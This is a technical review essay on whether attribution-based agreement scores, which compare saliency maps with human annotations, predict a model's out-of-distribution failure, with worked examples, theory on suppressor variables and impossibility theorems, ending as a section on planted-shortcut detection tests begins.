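# Do attribution-based agreement scores predict out-of-distribution failure?

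## What agreement scores measure and what counts as failure

An attribution method estimates how much each part of an input (a pixel, an image region, a word) mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. An agreement score measures how closely those estimates match the parts that people have marked as the ones that should matter. Researchers use such scores to judge whether a model is "right for the right reasons", and many expect a model that scores well to keep working when the data change.

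Much of the idea's appeal comes from cases like a horse classifier from 2015. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear classifier. They nearly tied on horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model, but their attributions had little in common. The network's highest attribution scores fell on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's fell on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

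Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found the tag in about one-fifth of the horse pictures. When they cut it out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. They named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A more recent review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists similar cases in medical imaging, where models rely on hospital identifiers, and in large language models, which rely on patterns in the prompt.

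The tag is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not after the data change. The horse's shape is a core feature because its relation to the label holds across the settings of interest. A person's outline of the horse is a reference annotation, which can also be a box, a set of clicks or some highlighted words. A saliency map shows attributions drawn over an image.

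In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers also call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because it is socially harmful. An agreement score measures how closely a model resembles humans, which can differ from how well it generalises to changed data. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night predicts the tides because both follow the phase of the moon. A forecaster could do fairly well using brightness, even though it does not cause the tides.

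### How attribution methods assign importance

A model gives class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ on input $x$, before it converts its scores into probabilities. The input gradient of pixel $i$ is $|\partial f_c/\partial x_i|$, the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it describes the function only near $x$. A pixel that matters a great deal can have a gradient near zero if the function has flattened out there.

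Integrated gradients deal with the flattening by starting from a baseline image $x'$, usually all zeros, and adding up gradients along the straight line to the real image:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, so they account for the whole change in output. The factor in front gives any pixel that equals the baseline a score of zero, however the model uses that pixel.

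Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks and works on a late layer instead of the pixels. The layer outputs feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $f_c$ over each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, computes $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$ at every grid position, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The output is typically a smooth blob because the grid may be only seven cells wide.

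Occlusion blanks out one patch of the image at a time and records how much $f_c$ changes, so it needs no gradients. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, for instance, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) slide a 12-by-12-pixel square across the image in steps of eight pixels and average the overlapping results. The method's weakness is that when either of two patches would be enough for the prediction, blanking one changes little, so both look unimportant.

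SHAP addresses that by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory. With $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

its average contribution over every order in which one could add the features. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so in practice people approximate. Dembinsky and colleagues group pixels into small regions, sample 512 subsets of regions and fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. The five methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction, and agreement scores move with the choice.

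### Four agreement scores and a worked example

Let $H$ be the set of pixels inside the reference annotation and $a_i$ the attribution of pixel $i$. Intersection over union (IoU) needs a yes-or-no map, so one first picks a threshold and keeps the set $S$ of pixels above it:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

The pointing game ignores everything except the top pixel. It gives 1 if the highest-scoring pixel lies in $H$ and 0 otherwise. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average both scores over a dataset to get one number per model. The share of attribution inside the mask, which Dembinsky and colleagues call Importance Mass, needs no threshold:

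$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i\in H}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Rank correlation suits graded annotations. For questions about images, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) scores each detected object's importance to people and to the model, then computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of objects and $d_i$ is the difference between an object's two ranks. If people rank five objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's attributions rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

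A 16-pixel image with a tag in its top-left corner illustrates the other scores. The numbers are attributions, and the four central pixels (in bold) form the reference annotation.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **4** | **3** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The attributions sum to 20 and the central four to 11, so the share is 0.55. The highest value is on the tag, so the pointing game gives 0. IoU depends on the threshold. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, keep the highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contains. Here those are the pixels with 6, 4, 3 and 3. Three of them are in the mask and the union has five pixels, so IoU is 3/5 = 0.6. When Bang and colleagues use input gradients, they keep pixels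 more than one standard deviation above the mean. That threshold is about 3.04 here, so only the 6 and the 4 remain, and IoU is 1/5 = 0.2.

The same map scores 0, 0.2, 0.55 or 0.6, depending on conventions unrelated to the model. Mask size also affects the score. A uniform map would get a share of 4/16 = 0.25 here, and 0.75 if the mask covered twelve pixels. Bach and colleagues corrected for this in 2015 by dividing the mean attribution outside the box by the mean inside. On this grid, that gives 0.75/2.75, or about 0.27, with lower values meaning more attention to the object.

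### Behavioural tests and faithfulness

One can also skip attributions and test how the model behaves when annotated features are removed. Ying and colleagues define three behavioural right-for-the-right-reasons (RRR) metrics. Sufficiency is the model's accuracy when it receives only the features people marked as important. Uncertainty is the average probability the model assigns to its prediction when it receives only the unimportant features; lower is better because those features don't support any answer. Invariance is how often the prediction from the important features alone stays the same when the experimenters add back a random selection of unimportant ones. Dembinsky and colleagues use a related metric, accuracy on the object alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone.

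Behavioural metrics and agreement scores rely on the same annotations, but they are not interchangeable. One of the training schemes Ying and colleagues tried raised invariance, a behavioural metric, from 77.9% to 93.1%, while the rank correlation with human importance fell from about 0.29 to 0.14. A poor result on a behavioural metric may also partly reflect the unusual input, since an image with most of its content blanked out resembles nothing in ordinary training data.

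An agreement score is computed from an attribution, which can misrepresent what the model relied on. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the prediction depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions. The generator's output will sound reasonable because it imitates human explanations, but nothing ties it to the decision. Similarly, an image attribution method that ignored the model and always highlighted the middle of the picture would get a perfect IoU on the grid above. It would also score fairly well on most photographs, because the subject tends to be near the centre.

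Agreement can also be low when the map is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a model relying on a coloured patch can have highly faithful maps, precisely because they highlight the patch. This low agreement is useful to anyone trying to detect shortcuts.

Common faithfulness measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales for their answers about text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after one deletes the features the attribution ranks highest, and a large drop is a good sign. Sufficiency is the drop after one keeps only those features, and here a small drop is good. (This sufficiency concerns features the attribution picked. The RRR metric of the same name concerns features people picked.)

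Ying and colleagues tested whether the relation between agreement and correctness depends on how faithful the explanations are, using four million predictions on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions. Among the most faithful explanations, the model's answer was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed most with people and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relation to correctness. These results concern single predictions pooled over many models, so they don't show whether a model's average agreement predicts how well that model will do on new data.

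### What counts as failure

A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on comes from a different process than its training data. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on new examples drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on examples drawn differently. Ying and colleagues created a shift by grouping questions by their first few words and dividing each group 80 to 20 between the ID and OOD sets, which changed the mix of question types. Their standard model scored 71.4% on ID questions and 36.8% on OOD ones.

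"Failure" can mean low OOD accuracy or a large drop from ID to OOD accuracy, and these definitions can rank models differently. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a larger drop than one that falls from 75% to 70%, but its OOD accuracy is still higher. For someone deciding which model to deploy, OOD accuracy usually matters more than the drop.

Shortcuts can also cause failures within a single test set, where average accuracy hides them. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both label and spurious feature. Bang and colleagues built an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with smiling as the label and hair colour (black or blond) as the spurious feature, which gives four groups. Two of the groups outnumbered the other two by 100 to 1 in the biased training set and by 10 to 1 in the biased test set. They trained a second model on equal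 numbers from all four groups.

| Training data | Biased test set | Balanced test set | Two common groups | Two rare groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 93.6% | 66.2% | 99.7%, 99.8% | 15.0%, 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Balanced | 91.8% | 92.4% | 90.8%, 91.2% | 95.0%, 92.0% | 90.8% |

The 93.6% and 15% figures are compatible because the common groups outweigh the rare ones ten to one. The common groups average 99.75% and the rare ones 31%, so the weighted mean is about 93.5%. The worse model scores slightly higher on the biased test set. Dembinsky and colleagues saw the same pattern when they planted increasingly strong shortcuts. ID accuracy rose, while accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts fell.

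### Where the idea came from

The slogan and the training method both come from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). They count a model as right for the right reasons if its decision rules hold up on new data and conform to expert knowledge of the field. This definition combines generalisation with conformity. It would be better to measure the two separately, because the reason to compute an agreement score is that conformity might predict generalisation.

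Their method adds a penalty to the training loss. An annotator supplies a matrix $A$ with $A_{nd}=1$ wherever feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$. With $y_{nk}$ for the true label and $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

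The first term rewards right answers, and the last is the usual penalty on large parameters $\theta_j$. The middle term pushes the input gradient towards zero on the features marked irrelevant. Ross and colleagues chose this over enlarging gradients on relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

They tried the method on Decoy MNIST, an altered version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Each image has a 4-by-4 grey swatch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the swatch's shade encodes the digit $y$ as $255-25y$, so a 3 has a swatch of shade 180 and a 7 has one of shade 80. In the test set, the shades are random. A small network that reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST scored 99.6% on the decoy training set and 55% on the decoy test set. Input gradients gave the swatch high scores, which showed that the network was relying on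 it. When they marked the swatches in $A$, test accuracy returned to the level on ordinary digits.

The accompanying argument is that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, then making them match domain knowledge should make the model's behaviour match it too. Decoy MNIST is a favourable setting for that argument because the annotation covers the shortcut exactly, only the swatch changes between training and test, and the penalty acts on the derivative of the model itself. Ross and colleagues also recovered the baseline accuracy without any annotation, by training a second network to have small gradients wherever the first had large ones, so agreement with people was not the only way to stop a network relying on the swatch.

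The idea spread well beyond decoy digits. Viviano and colleagues cite medical-imaging work that treated sensible saliency maps as evidence against overfitting, and they began their own study with the same assumption. Training against annotated regions is still a standard tool in *GridVQA-X* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of models that combine images and text.

### Three claims to test

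People who say that agreement predicts robustness may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

The detection claim is that a low score reveals a shortcut in a particular model, as the maps did for the horse classifier. Testing it requires models with known shortcuts and models without them, because a score that is low for both does not distinguish them. The causal claim is that raising a model's agreement score through training raises its OOD accuracy. Testing this requires a proper control, such as the same training with random annotations, because almost any extra penalty can change how a network generalises. The detection claim could be true and the causal claim false if training can change a model's attributions without changing much else about the model.

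The ranking claim is that among several models, those with higher agreement will have higher OOD accuracy. Practitioners would rely on this claim when choosing between models, but it is also the easiest to get wrong, because models that are accurate on ID data tend to be accurate on OOD data too, and ID accuracy is easy to measure. Suppose agreement correlates with ID accuracy at 0.6 and ID accuracy correlates with OOD accuracy at 0.86. Then agreement will have a seemingly useful correlation with OOD accuracy of about 0.6 × 0.86 ≈ 0.52, even if it adds no information beyond ID accuracy.

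The remedy is to test whether the score improves a prediction that already uses ID accuracy. Ying and colleagues did this for their RRR metrics on CLEVR-XAI. They fitted a statistical model of OOD accuracy on 90 trained networks, checked it on 10 others, and repeated the split 10,000 times. On the held-out networks, the sufficiency metric alone correlated with OOD accuracy at 0.333, and ID accuracy alone at 0.863. Adding all three behavioural metrics to ID accuracy lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

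## Theory: when agreement should forecast robustness

Agreement should predict robustness if three assumptions hold. The attribution must be faithful, so that features with low scores have little effect on the prediction. The reference annotation must cover the core features and nothing else. The shift must change only what lies outside the annotation, so that the core features keep their relation to the label. Under these assumptions, a model with perfect agreement depends only on features the shift leaves unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same. Computing an agreement score doesn't test any of these assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

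### The argument when every assumption holds

Write an image as an object $o$, which the annotation covers, and a background $b$. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the model's output $f(o,b)$ lies between −1 and 1. The shift replaces $b$ with $b'$ and leaves $o$ and $y$ alone. The change in squared error on that image is

$$(f(o,b')-y)^2-(f(o,b)-y)^2=\big[f(o,b')-f(o,b)\big]\big[f(o,b')+f(o,b)-2y\big].$$

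The last bracket lies between −4 and 4, so the mean squared error changes by at most four times the average size of the change in output. If a model ignores the background, its output and error stay the same, and if it relies on the background slightly, it can get only slightly worse.

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this kind to justify explanation-guided training, in which annotations or learned masks steer a model's attributions. As printed, the bound compares only the model's average output before and after the shift, which isn't enough to limit the error. For example, a model might output only a background cue, which is +1 or −1 equally often. If the cue matches the label in 95% of training images and 5% of new ones, the average output is zero both times, but the mean squared error rises from 0.2 to 3.8. The bound works only if it measures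 the change in output image by image.

Even the corrected bound limits only the drop in performance, so a model with a small drop can still perform poorly. For example, a model that gives every image the same answer has no drop.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, call a set of features invariant if the label's distribution given those features is the same in every setting. They prove that the best predictor built from an invariant set alone has the lowest worst-case squared error over all test distributions that preserve the invariance. One can check the invariance across several training settings, but not in a setting without data yet. They believe no nontrivial guarantee is possible without some untestable assumption of this type. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition under which using all the stable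 features is the most robust choice, and argues that a subset may do better when the condition fails. In that case, an annotation that covered exactly the stable features could favour a less robust model.

### A linear example

A model with two features is enough to show agreement working, and later to show it failing. Labels $y$ are +1 or −1, equally often. The core feature $c$ is the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The spurious feature $s$ is a cue plus noise with standard deviation 0.5, and the cue (also +1 or −1) matches the label in 95% of training cases. The model computes

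$$f=(1-k)\,c+k\,s$$

and predicts the sign of $f$. Its gradient is $1-k$ on the core feature and $k$ on the spurious one. If the annotation marks only the core feature, the share of attribution inside it is exactly $1-k$.

The score $f$ has mean $y$ when the cue matches the label and $(1-2k)y$ when it doesn't. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{(1-k)^2+k^2/4}$ in both cases. Accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$ on the matching cases and $\Phi((1-2k)/\sigma)$ on the others, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. ID accuracy weights these two accuracies 95% and 5%.

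| $k$ | Agreement | ID accuracy | Accuracy with a random cue | Accuracy with a reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 73% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 94% | 56% | 13% |

Agreement ranks the four models perfectly under both shifts. ID accuracy is a poor guide here, since it is lowest for the only model that the shifts don't hurt. The model with the highest ID accuracy, 94.6% near $k=0.65$, gets only about 27% right when the cue reverses. An agreement score would add a lot to ID accuracy in this case.

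The size of the shift still matters. If the cue still matches the label in more than about 60% of new cases, the model with $k=0.25$ is more accurate than one that ignores the cue. The break-even point is about 74% for $k=0.5$ and about 83% for $k=0.75$. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found something similar when they averaged over many possible test tasks. If the spurious relation varied around zero from task to task, the invariant features always gave the lower average error. If it varied around some other value, they did so only when the variation was large enough.

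A simulation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible reason why training would produce a large $k$. The example is the one-dimensional case of this simulation, which had 100 core and 100 spurious dimensions. The cue matched the label in 90% of cases, and the spurious features were much less noisy than the core ones. Worst-group error fell as low as 28.5% for small models but levelled off at around 55% for very large ones, even though the large models had better average accuracy and the training gave extra weight to the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise the few examples that contradict the cue and use the cue for everything else. When they replaced the spurious features with noise centred on zero, increasing model size no longer did any harm.

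Real networks can follow the same pattern if the data fit the assumptions closely enough. Viviano and colleagues made images of one or two crosses and added a small box, which was in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. They swapped the corners in the validation images. Their masks covered the crosses exactly. The AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0 for an ordinary network. Training methods that moved attribution away from the box also improved the AUC, and across random seeds IoU and AUC rose together.

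The one exception was a network trained on images with the pixels outside the masks shuffled. It could not have learned what the box predicted, and it generalised well, but its attribution maps on ordinary images still highlighted the box.

### When the annotation covers the wrong features

If the annotation in the linear example covers both features, agreement is 1 for every $k$, while accuracy under a reversed cue still ranges from 84% down to 13%. Bounding boxes can easily cause this problem, since a box drawn around a horse will often include its rider. A classifier that detects riders would then get as high an agreement score as one that recognizes the shape of a horse, but it would fail on horses without riders.

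An annotation can also be too narrow. Suppose there are two core features, each equal to the label plus independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the annotator marks only one of them. A model that averages them has an agreement of 0.5 and is 92% accurate, in training and after any shift that doesn't affect the two features. A model that uses only the marked feature has perfect agreement but is 84% accurate. Agreement therefore favors the less accurate model, even though the more accurate one is not fragile. Something similar may happen with medical images, where useful context can lie outside a lesion's outline.

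Hong and colleagues prove in general that the lowest achievable error using part of the object can't be below the lowest error using all of it, and that it is strictly higher if the omitted part carries extra information about the label. Masks from general-purpose segmentation software can leave out part of the object or include background. Hong and colleagues show a picture of dogs in which the software mostly outlined the surroundings.

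Human annotators have a different limitation because they can mark only the features they know about. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a model may use a complex but real pattern that experts haven't discovered, and that an expert might then reject a correct explanation. The annotation also doesn't help to predict whether such a pattern will survive a distribution shift.

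Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. A colour cast from a particular camera adds roughly the same amount to every pixel. If a model detects the cast by averaging the whole image, its gradient is uniform, so its agreement depends only on the size of the mask and is high for close-ups, where the mask is large. Blur can be more misleading, because sharpness is easiest to judge at edges, so a model that detects blur may well highlight the outline of the object.

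Text has a similar problem. A model that decides whether one sentence follows from another could count the words the two sentences share. Those are often the words a person would highlight when explaining the right answer, and the shortcut lies in how the model combines them. In related work on medical images, Viviano and colleagues concluded that the root cause of poor generalisation may not always be "spatially defined".

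### When the attribution misleads or the shift reaches the core

A small change to the linear example makes the gradient misleading. Let the model use only the sign of the spurious feature:

$$f=(1-k)\,c+k\,\text{sign}(s)$$

The sign function is constant except at zero, so the gradient on $s$ is zero for almost every input and agreement is 1 for every $k$ below 1. With $k=0.75$, ID accuracy is 93%, but accuracy is below 5% when the cue is reversed. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't capture a shift as large as turning the cue from +1 to −1.

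The gradient share also depends on the units of each feature. If someone records the spurious feature in units ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold, and the same model needs only a tenth of the weight on it. The predictions don't change, but for $k=0.75$ the gradient share on the core feature rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Models that share the same inputs can still be compared, because their ranking stays the same. But an absolute threshold is hard to defend, such as a rule that any model below 0.5 must be using a shortcut.

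Agreement can also mispredict robustness when the shift affects the core feature rather than the cue. Suppose the cue still matches the label in 95% of cases, but the core feature becomes noisier, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, as could happen if a hospital bought a cheaper scanner. Accuracy is then 69% for $k=0$, 74% for $k=0.25$, 82% for $k=0.5$ and 91% for $k=0.75$. The ranking by agreement is now the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, even though the attributions are correct and the annotation marks exactly the feature people consider relevant.

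So a model with a given agreement score can have good or bad OOD accuracy, depending on the shift. A user who knows what is likely to change can sometimes tell which to expect. When researchers pool many kinds of shift, they should expect a weak correlation between agreement and OOD accuracy, even if every attribution is perfect.

### Suppressor variables

The best possible model may need features that have no relation to the label, which statisticians call suppressor variables. Low agreement caused by attribution on irrelevant features is therefore not necessarily evidence of a mistake.

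Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simple example with two features:

$$x_1 = y+\eta, \qquad x_2=\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is noise independent of the label. The second feature contains only noise, so it is useless alone. But a model with weights 1 and −1 computes $x_1-x_2=y$ and is always right. Its gradient has the same magnitude on both features, which correctly describes the function, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output. An annotator asked which feature is related to the label would mark only $x_1$, so this perfect model would get an agreement score of 0.5.

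Partial suppression gives similar results. Wilming and colleagues also let the two features have correlated noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$. The best linear model then gives the suppressor a weight of $-r s_1/s_2$ relative to a weight of 1 on the informative feature. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size, and using the suppressor raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%. They note that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, so looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't avoid the problem.

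Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model adjusts for age, and an attribution method will highlight age. They suggest that lighting and weather may play the same role in photographs. By the same logic, high attribution on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that a model is removing the influence of that attribute from its other inputs. Brain-imaging researchers routinely deal with this problem. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* warns that a small brain region with no relevant information can get a large weight because it helps cancel noise it shares with other regions.

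Nonlinear models also have suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which the label is the sign of the product of two hidden signals, $u_1u_2$. The model sees $x_1=u_1+d$, $x_2=u_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where $d$ is noise. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, and the gradient of that product is $(u_2,\;u_1,\;u_1-u_2)$. If the signals have opposite signs, the third component is as large in magnitude as the other two together, so agreement is exactly 0.5. If they have the same sign, agreement is higher, and it reaches 1 when they are equal. The classifier is always right, but its agreement scores are systematically higher for one class than for the other.

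Whether a suppressor makes a model fragile depends on the shift, but the low agreement score is the same in either case. In the example with $x_1=y+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, so that a model using $x_1$ alone is 84% accurate. If the noise triples in both features, that model falls to 63%, while the model with the suppressor still makes no errors. If instead $x_2$ becomes unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model with the suppressor falls from 100% to 76%, below the simpler model's 84%.

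The usual faithfulness tests don't help separate suppressors from shortcuts. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods give to the suppressor. They found that these scores are generally nonzero for gradients, integrated gradients, the standard forms of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. Pixel flipping, a faithfulness test that removes features much as comprehensiveness does, also generally gives the suppressor a nonzero score. Removing a suppressor hurts performance, so a method that highlights it will rightly look faithful.

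Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. Pattern, for example, replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the example the output is $y$, which is independent of the suppressor, so the covariance is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extended Pattern to nonlinear models by applying it in the neighbourhood of each input, and in their example the suppressor's score was almost zero.

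This fix has a drawback for forecasting robustness, though. In the linear example, the model with $k=0$ ignores the spurious feature, but that feature still covaries with the model's output because both are related to the label. Pattern gives it 0.9 against 2 for the core feature, so agreement is 0.69. With $k=0.75$, agreement is 0.50. The models stay in the same order, but the gap is much smaller than with gradients, and the model that ignores the spurious feature appears to use it. Pattern identifies which inputs carry information that shows up in the output. To predict what happens when a spurious feature changes, one needs to know what the function does with that feature.

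### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for neural networks, some widely used attributions guarantee almost nothing about how a model responds to a feature. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

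Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who looks at an attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near some input. For spurious features, the descriptions might be that the output doesn't react to a watermark, or that it changes by at least some amount. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates when the second or the first description is true, each taken over the least favourable model that fits it. The main theorem is that, for any rule the user adopts,

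$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than random guessing.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give the feature a score of $f(x)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Suppose one model rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. At $x=1$ its attribution is 1, although small changes there have no effect. Another model starts at 0, rises, and then slopes back down to 0 at $x=1$. Its attribution there is 0, although it is sensitive to small changes. The proof generalises this by bending the function somewhere between the baseline and the input, so that a model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution value.

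The theorem assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The theorem doesn't assume that training would ever produce the bent functions, so on its own it leaves open whether attributions work for the networks people use.

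For curves of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn at random, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which features the output was sensitive to and in which direction. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method tested was near chance on images.

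The image results look bad for agreement scores, but they come from a hard task involving single pixels, altered by up to 10% of their range, on individual images. An agreement score sums attributions over a region and then averages over a test set, which may cancel much of the noise. A shift also usually replaces a whole region. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for all models, but average agreement could still correlate with OOD accuracy among ordinary trained networks. Only experiments can show whether it does.

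The theorems also leave several reliable methods standing. Linear models pose no problem, which is why the shares in the linear example were informative. For any differentiable model, the plain gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. And one can always skip attributions and query the model, changing the feature and recording the output. If the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

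$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For one feature with $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten watermark pixels need roughly 20,000 queries. Someone who already suspects a particular shortcut can do far better by removing it or swapping it, since then there are only a few changes to test.

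### Adversarial robustness is a different property

One theorem does link the appearance of a saliency map to robustness, and it is easy to mistake it for support for agreement scores. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, wanted to explain why networks trained to resist adversarial attacks have clearer saliency maps. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that alters the prediction. They define robustness at an image $x$ as the size of the smallest such change, and alignment as

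$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

which is large when the gradient points in the same direction as the image itself. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the two quantities are equal. Both are the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes.

For neural networks the relation is looser. Etmann and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, varying the strength of a penalty that makes attacks harder. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off for the digits. Within a single network trained on digits, robust images also tended to have high alignment, but within one trained on ImageNet, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation across images. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet network being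 much less linear.

Alignment and adversarial robustness differ from agreement and OOD accuracy. Alignment compares the gradient with the whole image, including the background, and uses no annotation. Adversarial robustness concerns the smallest change that would alter a prediction, whereas OOD accuracy depends on changes that actually occur, which may be large. In the linear example, two models can have the same alignment and adversarial robustness but very different OOD accuracy. For a noise-free image with $c=s=1$, alignment and adversarial robustness both equal $1/\sqrt{(1-k)^2+k^2}$. This is 1 for the model that uses only the core feature and 1.41 for $k=0.5$. It is 1.26 for both $k=0.25$ and $k=0.75$, but they are 74% and 13% accurate, respectively, when the cue reverses.

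The example also suggests that training against attacks could push a model towards a shortcut, since an attacker has to make a larger change to fool a model that spreads its weight over both features. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves this for a linear regression with separate core and spurious features. Adversarial training increases the model's reliance on spurious features when the size of an attack is measured by the sum of the changes or by Euclidean distance. When it is measured by the largest change to any one feature, this happens only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. The added reliance can make the model less accurate once the spurious correlation changes.

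## Detection tests with planted shortcuts

The detection claim is that attributions reveal when a model relies on a shortcut. To test it, researchers plant a cue in the training data. They then add or remove the cue to check that one model relies on it and another doesn't, and see whether the two models' attributions differ. Bang and colleagues broadly follow this plan with pairs of digit and smile classifiers, as do Dembinsky and colleagues with planted shortcuts.

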